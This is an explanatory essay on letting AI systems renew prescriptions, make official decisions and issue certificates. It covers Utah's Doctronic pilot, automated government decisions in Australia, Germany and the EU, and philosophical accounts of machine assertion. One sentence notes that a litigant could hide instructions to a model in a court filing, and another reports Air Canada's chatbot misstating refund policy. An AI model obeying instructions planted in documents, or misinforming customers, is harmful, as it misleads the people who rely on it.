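The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In an April letter, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Board members argued that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that 11 of the 14 members signed the letter.

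Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the software had to ask about the same things a doctor would. The physician's review answered the board's objection to phase one, but not to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised the same concern about any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

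In May the state made the better argument that ordinary renewals often get little review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests, paying limited attention to recent blood tests or changes in the patient's health. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

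The state described how doctors often renew prescriptions in practice, rather than how the board said they should. If a doctor's approval is usually a quick click, replacing it with a set of relevant questions could make patients safer. But the state had no precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, and it conceded that its comparisons were imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Past records matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

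Blood tests are the clearest gap. In its memorandum, the state defended the drug list on the ground that it left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use, according to Nonalgorithmic. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, by Jaiswal and colleagues (JAMA Internal Medicine, August 2026), notes that public documents did not show that the system could see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The paper concludes, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

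The same memorandum proposed stricter rules for some drugs and recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can upset the body's salts, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. For most other drugs, the state preferred to encourage rather than require patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment. It worried that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

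Deciding drug by drug whether a renewal needs a doctor's sign-off is more sensible than either side's general position. The waiver shows that a human has to authorise renewals only because a rule requires it, since the state suspended the rule without changing what a renewal is. The case for requiring a doctor as a precaution is weak for an allergy tablet and strong for a blood thinner, where the decision can depend on kidney function, which a patient can't report from memory.

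### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

When a doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient knows who is responsible. The doctor could lose their licence and usually has malpractice insurance. Jaiswal and colleagues argued that an automated renewal spreads responsibility across the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

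The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, but the company tried to restrict that right in its terms, which stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient's fees would exceed $200 only after more than 50 renewals in six months. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's later slides listed changes to the terms among the improvements. But at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues reported that the terms still capped damages, denied any physician–patient relationship and required individual arbitration.

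Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Insurance helps only if the patient can bring a claim. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs, mostly because no one has brought them the question. A harmed patient might also struggle to prove what happened, because Utah excused Doctronic from the usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. The company must log every decision the software makes, and that log could be better evidence than a doctor's brief note if the patient can get it.

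The state could have settled much of this before the first patient used the system. Doctronic wanted the waiver, and the state could have required it to accept full liability for wrong renewals in return.

### Federal law and the FDA

Utah can waive only its own laws, and the agreement leaves federal law in place. The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires prescription drugs to be prescribed by a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. In January 2025 the Arizona congressman David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorised it. In July 2026 federal law still limited prescribing to licensed professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Schweikert's bill will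 lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The FDA also regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain programs that advise health professionals, provided the professionals can review the reasons for the advice themselves. In January 2026 the FDA took a more relaxed view of such programs, but the exemption doesn't cover software that deals directly with patients, as Doctronic's does. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

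The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This is an enforcement choice that the agency could reverse, and it does not federally authorise Doctronic to prescribe.

Some states are considering permanent rules. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. In one model from Utah's slides, which resembles a doctor's career, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement. Bressman has also called for licensing standards. A licence would be more honest than the present arrangement, because the prescription could name the system that made the decision.

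In October Utah went further and authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Doctors must review every case, which is a reasonable extra precaution because no clinician has yet chosen the drug. The state announced the pilot alongside others, including one for physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

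### Devices that report without a doctor

Since 2018, software has made one kind of diagnosis without a clinician, with the FDA's authorisation. LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs both of the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has found more than mild disease, without a doctor having to look at the photographs. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should have another test in a year.

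Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed the system, and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an independent reading centre, which used more detailed images. Among the 819 people they could analyse, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% before the trial.

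The software therefore missed about one in eight of the patients who needed a specialist. That would be a poor result if the alternative were a careful eye examination, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly examination. The test also isn't designed to detect glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a negative result doesn't mean the patient's eyes are healthy.

Abràmoff has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for its errors when clinics use it as directed, and his company carries malpractice insurance for this. The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019. As with an audit firm's signature, an organisation takes responsibility for the result, and no individual claims to have reached it. The company accepts liability for the software's diagnosis, but not for the clinic's mistakes, such as photographing the wrong patient or never sending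 the referral.

The rules required a human to make this diagnosis until the FDA allowed software to do it, after a trial in the setting where clinics would use the software. Utah put its renewal system into use first and is collecting evidence during use. The difference matters less while doctors check every renewal, but it would matter a great deal in phase three.

In Europe, software can report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the European safety mark for this use in 2022. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. This design prevents it from wrongly reporting cancer, but if it wrongly clears an X-ray, a radiologist may never see it.

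Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals, using the judgement of specialist chest radiologists as the standard. It flagged 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal images, compared with about 72% for the radiologists' original reports. The radiologists who wrote those reports knew the patients' histories and may have left out minor findings on purpose, so the comparison probably overstates the software's advantage.

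ChestLink's confidence was high enough to clear only 120 of the normal X-rays (28%). It would also have cleared ten abnormal ones, including one critical case. Radiologists would therefore have had about 130 fewer of the 1,529 X-rays to read, but about one in 13 of those cleared would have been abnormal. Hospitals have to decide whether the reduced workload is worth the errors. A clinic with healthier patients would probably save more time.

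A safety mark does not determine who may sign the report. European Union radiation law makes a health professional clinically responsible for each medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. National rules determine how a hospital can meet that duty if nobody has looked at the image. A radiologist may become less necessary as a precaution before the rule changes.

### Fewer readers for each mammogram

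AI can also reduce the number of people who check an image while keeping at least one. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

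Interim results showed that this cut the number of readings by 44%. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

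The last row is the most useful test of safety, because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one the radiologists missed. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate does not by itself show that more women will survive.

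The second reader was a precaution, and the trial is good evidence that most mammograms don't need a second reader if software has scored them. A radiologist read every image in both groups, so the trial doesn't show that software can read mammograms alone. It also doesn't show how well radiologists would do after years of relying on the scores.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. To get the same saving, an American clinic would have to remove the only reader, which the Swedish trial did not test and federal mammography law does not allow.

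## Can a machine make an official decision?

An official who grants a visa mostly exercises a power that comes from a statute, whereas a doctor who approves a prescription gives an opinion about a patient. A legislature can therefore also give legal effect to a program's output. Australia has done so for visas since 2001, and Germany for tax assessments since 2017. Lawmakers disagree more about decisions that involve discretion, and they have kept contested court cases for human judges.

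### Signing a bill and deciding to sign it

An autopen is a machine that copies a person's signature with a real pen. The US Constitution requires that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it", and the White House asked the Justice Department whether using an autopen would meet that requirement. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005), the department's lawyers advised that a president who has decided to approve a bill may direct a subordinate to affix the president's signature. They relied on an old rule of English law. In 1701, for example, a judge held that authorising someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in one's name was the same as endorsing it oneself. But the lawyers stressed that a president could not delegate the decision to approve the bill.

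Barack Obama used this procedure in May 2011, when he was in France and parts of the Patriot Act were about to expire. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?* discussed the plan at the time. Under the department's reasoning, an AI agent could operate the autopen once the president had approved a particular bill, but it could not choose which bills to approve.

Joe Biden's staff used an autopen for many of the pardons and shortened sentences he granted near the end of his presidency. In December 2025 Donald Trump declared the autopen documents void. In a hostile opinion piece, *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?*, Green (2026) accepts that Biden had the authority to issue them but argues that there is no evidence, such as recordings or decision logs, that he ordered them. Biden told the New York Times in July 2025 that he made every decision himself. Both sides therefore accept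 that the president had to decide, but they dispute whether he did. By June 2026 no court had ruled on Trump's declaration, according to Green, and the authorities had not re-arrested any of the people Biden released.

Biden told the newspaper that for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria rather than each name. A president can pardon a class of people without naming them, as Jimmy Carter did by proclamation for Vietnam draft evaders in 1977. An agent could apply criteria as clear as "convicted of this offence between these dates" to 10,000 files, and the president would still have made the decision. But whoever applies a criterion like "has shown remorse" makes part of the decision.

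### A tax letter that nobody meant to send

The autopen dispute rests on the assumption that an official decision needs a person to make it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered on appeal whether that is true.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for late payment. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer spoke to both men, typed details into a template for bulk letters, and had the letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, including estimated interest. Pintarich gave the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

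All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision of this kind requires a conclusion, reached through a mental process, and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much and had meant to leave the question for later. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare.

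Duncan Kerr dissented. He wrote that the majority's description of a decision might soon be "an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. He argued that an official who signs a dictated letter without noticing the typist's mistake has still made a decision, and can correct it only through the proper procedures.

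Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. In a post reporting the refusal, The Tax Institute (2018) called the legal distinction practically no help in running a modern tax system.

Kerr's test is better for people who deal with the government. Like Jonathan Mance's approach to the bitcoin trades in Singapore, it depends on what an outsider could see. Pintarich and his bank could read the letter, but they could not know what the officer had concluded. The majority's test could also cause trouble for agencies. If an AI agent sent out benefit refusals that no official had considered, the recipients could argue that the agency had not yet decided their claims.

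The ruling has limits, though. No one had set up the tax office's software to make decisions about interest, and the majority accepted that its definition might not suit every legal question. Parliament can also override the ruling.

### Statutes that put an official's name to a computer's decision

Australian government lawyers now assume that an agency needs express permission from Parliament before a computer can make a decision under an Act. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) also tells agencies to nominate, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility. The law then usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own.

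Parliament added section 495A to the Migration Act in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. The section lets the minister arrange for computer programs "under the Minister's control" to do anything that migration law allows or requires the minister to do, including making decisions, according to the Department of Immigration and Citizenship's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012). The Act then treats the minister as having made the decision, so a traveller can receive a valid visa within minutes without the minister knowing about the application.

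A statute of this kind can make the visa valid, so granting a visa needed a human only because a rule required one, and Parliament has changed that rule. The statute can't make it true that the minister considered the application, so a letter stating that "the minister has carefully considered your case" would still be false.

In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) write that Australia had 46 such provisions by 2024. They knew of none that expressly covered discretionary decisions until the government proposed one for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The amendment became law in August (Federal Register of Legislation, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*, 2026).

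According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), a program may take action that involves exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or even "a state of mind being formed", which usually means being satisfied that a claimant meets some requirement. The head of the agency must first publish a procedure that lists particular circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. The program must be able to identify those circumstances objectively. Any case that doesn't fit the list goes to a person.

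For example, the program could approve a claim for cheap equipment if the equipment is on an approved list and consistent with the claimant's existing plan. The claimant would receive a notice that a computer program had made the decision. They would keep any right of review they would have if a person had made it, and the head of the agency could replace the program's decision with a better one.

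The head of the agency exercises the discretion once, in advance, for a whole class of claims, much as a car maker does when it programs a computer to reorder brake pads. The program itself doesn't weigh anything, despite the wording about states of mind. An agent built on a language model would fit this scheme poorly, because nobody can list in advance what it will conclude from a claimant's letter.

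Brennan and colleagues object that discretion exists for cases the rule-makers did not foresee. A decision-maker who applies a fixed list can't notice that a claimant's situation is unusual in a way the list doesn't cover. They would allow automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person affected, and they pointed out that every example in the government's original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. Their objection is strong for refusals. A disabled person whose case matches an "always no" entry may go without support until someone reviews the decision, and many people never ask for a review. The objection has little force against approvals such as the one for cheap equipment. California made the same distinction for health insurers, whose software may approve care but not refuse it.

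They also criticised the bill for letting only the head of the agency replace a program's decision, because every request would then go through one office. The government did agree to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they begin, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026).

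### Germany's line at discretion

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. This applies whether the outcome is good or bad for the citizen. Discretion here means a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal garage. A margin of judgement means an assessment that courts largely leave to the authority, such as an examiner's mark.

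Tax assessments mostly follow from the figures, and a separate tax statute lets computers issue them. A taxpayer can get an official to look at the return by writing in a free-text box that something about it needs individual attention. This is a useful safeguard because the taxpayer knows what is unusual about the case and can take it out of the automated system. Under the Australian disability scheme, by contrast, the agency's list determines which cases a person reviews.

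The legislature could also change Section 35a, or make an exception for a particular field in a later statute. The argument for keeping the rule used to be that computers could only apply fixed rules, but that is weaker now that a language model can read five pages about a family's circumstances and respond to the details. The remaining arguments are about whether the model responds consistently and whether anyone can correct it, and tests could help settle both.

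### When a score counts as the decision

A government or company could try to avoid such limits by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation partly addresses this problem. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

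SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it had merely supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that the woman would have no effective remedy if only the lender's final step counted. SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

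The Australian majority held that there was no decision because it found no human conclusion, while the European court treated a number that no human had considered as a decision. The courts were applying different laws to different questions, but the European approach is more useful for dealing with AI agents. If a housing officer signs almost every refusal that an agent recommends, the recommendation may itself be the decision under Article 22, and the officer's signature would not remove the applicant's rights. Some laws on employers' automated decisions address the same problem by requiring human review.

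In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders would have more freedom to automate, but the SCHUFA judgment would probably stand because the proposal does not redefine what a decision is.

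The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but since February 2026 it has allowed most significant automated decisions, provided that people are told about them and can contest them and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. The UK now counts a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token approval should not be enough to take a decision outside these rules.

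### A judge who consulted ChatGPT

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, heard an appeal about whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic boy's treatment. The judge upheld a lower court's ruling in the boy's favor. The judgment included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions, one of which was whether an autistic child was exempt from such fees.

The case reached Colombia's Constitutional Court, which used it to set out how judges may use AI. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) ordered the insurer not to charge the fees and to cover the boy's travel. *La sentenza T-323/2024* recounts that the court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. Under the ruling, judges may use AI for support, but it may not replace them in assessing the evidence or deciding the case. The court also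 ordered the judiciary's governing body to send the ruling to every court in the country, and that body did so with a plain-language guide (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024)).

The US Justice Department made the same distinction about the autopen, and it is equally hard to check here. The order of the reasoning in a judgment doesn't prove the order in which the judge thought. This judge's account is believable because he agreed with the lower court. It would be harder to accept from a judge who had asked ChatGPT first and then overturned the ruling.

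### Why have a human judge?

One reason to leave official decisions to people is that they can use discretion. A judge sentencing a thief, for example, can take account of a sick child at home. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The earlier researchers had varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions but precedent did not, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o. Some people will see the judges' response as mercy and others as bias. The experiment tested only one older model on one case, and a court could instruct a model to give more weight to personal circumstances.

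Judges also have to give reasons, so that the losing side can see why it lost and decide whether to appeal. A language model can write clear reasons, but they may not describe what produced its answer. The same is sometimes true of a judge's reasons. An appeal court mostly tests whether the written reasons justify the result, and it could test a model's reasons in the same way.

The right to be heard is a better argument for having a human decide. People who lose a case often care whether someone listened to them, and some will not feel that a program listened, however closely its answer follows their argument. In practice, a party could also hide instructions to the model in a court filing or, like the fraudster with the notary app, rehearse on a copy of the model beforehand.

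Search warrants are different because the suspect usually doesn't know about the application, so the judge doesn't hear from them, and the judge often gives no written reasons. The judge is mainly there as a check independent of the police. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed court clerks who were not lawyers to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, but required them to be neutral and detached from the police, and able to judge whether there was probable cause.

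A program might one day pass the second part of that test. Its neutrality would depend on who supplied it and how the supplier was paid. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the same court rejected a system in which a justice of the peace received $5 for each search warrant he issued and nothing for those he refused. A company that charged per warrant would have a similar conflict of interest, and so might one that also sold report-writing software to the police. For now, federal rules give the task of issuing warrants to judges.

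### Has any country let AI decide cases?

No country appears to let an AI system decide contested court cases without a judge. Estonia's justice ministry has denied 2019 news reports that the country was building a "robot judge" for small claims. China's courts use AI widely, but the Supreme People's Court told them in 2022 that AI must never rule in place of a judge. In private arbitration, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone, but a human arbitrator must review and sign the award.

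Courts automate some uncontested cases, and Germany did so long before language models. A German creditor can apply for a payment order, which a court's computer can process and issue. The order carries the court's seal and needs no signature. It must include a notice to the debtor that the court has not checked whether the creditor is entitled to the money. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the dispute can go to a judge. Otherwise, the creditor can obtain an enforceable order without a judge having considered whether the debt exists.

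## Can an AI system assert or promise anything itself?

A German debtor has to respond to a payment order issued by a court computer because a statute gives the order legal force, even though nobody at the court has vouched for the creditor's claim. Most certificates have little legal force of their own, and people rely on them because someone vouches for what they state. Even if a legislature gives legal effect to a program's certificate, it can't settle by statute whether the program has vouched for anything.

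### The argument from commitment

The case against machine certificates has four steps:

1. To certify something is to assert it and stand behind it.
2. Standing behind a statement means that other people can challenge the speaker about it, and sanction the speaker if it was false or careless.
3. Nobody can do both of these things to a present AI system.
4. A certificate that such a system issues in its own name is therefore empty.

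Certifying is a speech act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* roughly defines as an act people can perform by saying they are doing so. An engineer can certify a design by writing "I certify this design", but can't convince anyone just by writing "I convince you". Saying the words is not always enough, since an actor who says "I promise" as part of a play hasn't made a promise.

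Certifying a statement surely includes accepting responsibility for it. Someone who wrote "I certify that these drawings are safe, but don't hold me to it" would not have certified them.

Language models already respond fairly well to challenges. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that advanced chatbots usually defend their claims when questioned, explain their reasons and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported. An agent that had checked a footbridge design could answer questions about the loads. The argument therefore depends on whether a speaker has to be open to sanctions in order to assert anything. Philosophers disagree about this partly because they disagree about what an assertion is.

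### Three accounts of assertion

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief. The speaker need not hold the belief, since liars make assertions too, but must be able to believe or disbelieve what they say. In Paul Grice's influential version, the speaker must also intend the listener to form a belief, and to form it partly by recognising that intention.

Whether language models have beliefs is partly an empirical question. Williams and Bayne describe experiments on two models from Meta's LLaMA family, in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. We would expect a belief to behave like this, but the experiments don't show that the models had the intentions Grice required.

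A second account, which Timothy Williamson defended in 2000, defines assertion by a rule, much as rules define chess. The rule is to assert only what one knows. A speaker who breaks it still makes an assertion, but a speaker must be subject to the rule to assert anything. A model trained for accuracy may conform to the rule most of the time without being subject to it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models understand what asserting requires of a speaker, using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Overall, the models judged these sentences worse than ordinary ones and better than contradictions, as people do. They could also tell asserting from reciting. Models using step-by-step reasoning accepted the Moore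 sentences 53 percentage points more often when a pupil was reading the first half from a worksheet, while acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by 6 points.

The researchers then asked the models what a speaker with certain evidence and beliefs could say and, separately, what evidence and beliefs the speaker of a given sentence could have. The models' answers to the two questions did not match. Their written reasoning suggested they were recalling a rule about the paradox, and some of them mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The study tested mostly open models and did not include the strongest available, so this weakness may not last.

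The third account comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as a commitment. A speaker who claims that a pipe is copper must give reasons if asked and accept what follows from the claim, such as that the pipe conducts electricity. Listeners keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim, and they take the speaker's actions into account. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) repeats Brandom's example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave. The child has said the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to.

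On Brandom's account, the obstacle to a language model asserting or promising anything is its role in this practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people assess a model's outputs as part of their own scorekeeping, but that the model undertakes no commitments and keeps no score.

The commitment account fits certificates best, even if another account is right about assertion in general. If assertion requires only something like belief, a chatbot may be able to assert that a film starts at eight. That would not mean it could certify a bridge, because the reader of a certificate also wants someone to be accountable for it.

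### Does a machine have anything to lose?

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) gives the most direct argument that present AI systems cannot assert. Butlin and Viebahn think an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text produces probable text, whether or not it is true. Further training to answer correctly may give its outputs that function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that nobody can sanction even a model trained this way.

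Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and chatbots may be sensitive to this, since developers use human ratings to train them. But Butlin and Viebahn see no reason to think that a poor rating is bad for a chatbot. A chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about something, for a poor rating to be bad for it.

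They compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say the complaints punished it.

People can make assertions when they are beyond punishment, so a speaker need not face a legal penalty. American courts, for example, admit some statements by dying people about who attacked them. This example still supports the idea that something must matter to the speaker. Courts traditionally trusted these statements because they assumed a dying person would fear divine judgement, and most dying people also care whether anyone believes them.

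Sanctions serve two purposes for the reader of a certificate. They give the signer a reason to check, and they can give an injured person someone to claim compensation from. Retraining may make a model more careful even if it has no interests, so it can partly serve the first purpose, but it doesn't give the owner of a collapsed footbridge anyone to claim from.

### Quasi-assertion and proto-assertion

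Some philosophers think that whether a machine can assert anything matters less than it seems, because listeners can learn from a machine in the same way as from a person. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller (2020) asked why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. They called the computer's version a quasi-assertion. A passenger who hears that the gate has changed learns the same thing either way.

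Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, accepts that it isn't enough to reply that computers lack beliefs. Beliefs might play no part in how the passenger comes to know about the gate, as long as the announcement reliably reflects the airport's information. He argues instead that the two announcements pass on knowledge in different ways:

- In a successful conversation, a cooperative speaker takes the listener's goal into account and tries to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect.
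- Anyone who shows us this respect is owed it in return, since we would otherwise be taking advantage of them.
- We don't owe this respect to present language models, so they can't be showing it to us.
- They are therefore not cooperative speakers, and they can't pass on knowledge in the way that a successful assertion does.

The argument's weakest step is the claim that we owe models nothing. Someone who already thinks that a model cares about getting things right for its users would reject that claim. The argument also fits conversation better than certificates. A notary who doesn't care about the eventual buyer of a house can still issue a good certificate. People ask strangers for signatures and seals partly because they can't count on a stranger's respect, and the stranger's liability gives them another reason to trust the certificate.

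Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters. They compare a chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has told her parents something, but she may not fully understand the word, her listeners' minds or the rules about telling the truth. Chatbots also meet some of the conditions for assertion and partially meet others, though not the same ones as toddlers.

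Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, doubt that it makes sense to perform a speech act "to some degree". But degrees seem right for assertion in general, since children learn to assert gradually. They are less useful for certificates, because a bank needs to know whether it has one. The law does, however, accept informative speech from people who can't take an oath. In criminal trials in England and Wales, children under 14 give unsworn evidence, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves. Courts could treat a machine's statements similarly, as unsworn evidence.

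### When a machine speaks for someone else

Even if a machine can't make commitments of its own, its speech may commit someone else. Philip Nickel argues in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) that a person or company can be responsible, by law or convention, for what a machine says. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. The father is responsible for the request, even though his daughter speaks the words.

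Green and Michel develop proxy speech with two imaginary machines. The first is a traffic system that photographs a speeding car and sends the driver a letter demanding €50. The letter ends with a notice that it is computer-generated and "valid without signature". Green and Michel doubt that such a simple system asserts anything. The second is a police robot that watches the traffic, questions drivers and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to €20. They think the robot could perform genuine speech acts on the police department's behalf, without the complex intentions that Grice required, as long as it stayed within the department's own commitments.

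A company may be held responsible for what its AI system says. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that, by the same reasoning, a customer's responsibility for what their agent tells a company would depend on whether the customer had authorised the statement. The company usually has no evidence either way, so the paper proposes that agents carry a checkable record of what their users have allowed.

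Proxy speech is harder to identify when a general chatbot answers a stranger's question. Williams and Bayne object that often no person or company is clearly the one speaking. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the same difficulty in court. Because a chatbot can't speak in law, someone else must be responsible for harm that its words cause. In *Garcia*, a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, the plaintiff blamed the company, whose motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible.

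Butlin and Viebahn have another objection, which applies even when the speaker's employer is clear. Someone who reads out a script is a mouthpiece, and the assertion belongs to whoever wrote it. A spokesperson with more freedom makes assertions of their own about what the employer thinks, and can be at fault for getting them wrong. If chatbots are like spokespeople, they need the abilities that the proxy theory was meant to avoid requiring, but if they are mouthpieces, the theory explains little about what makes them special. In his version of the theory, Chirag Arora (2024) accepts the second option, and so counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions too.

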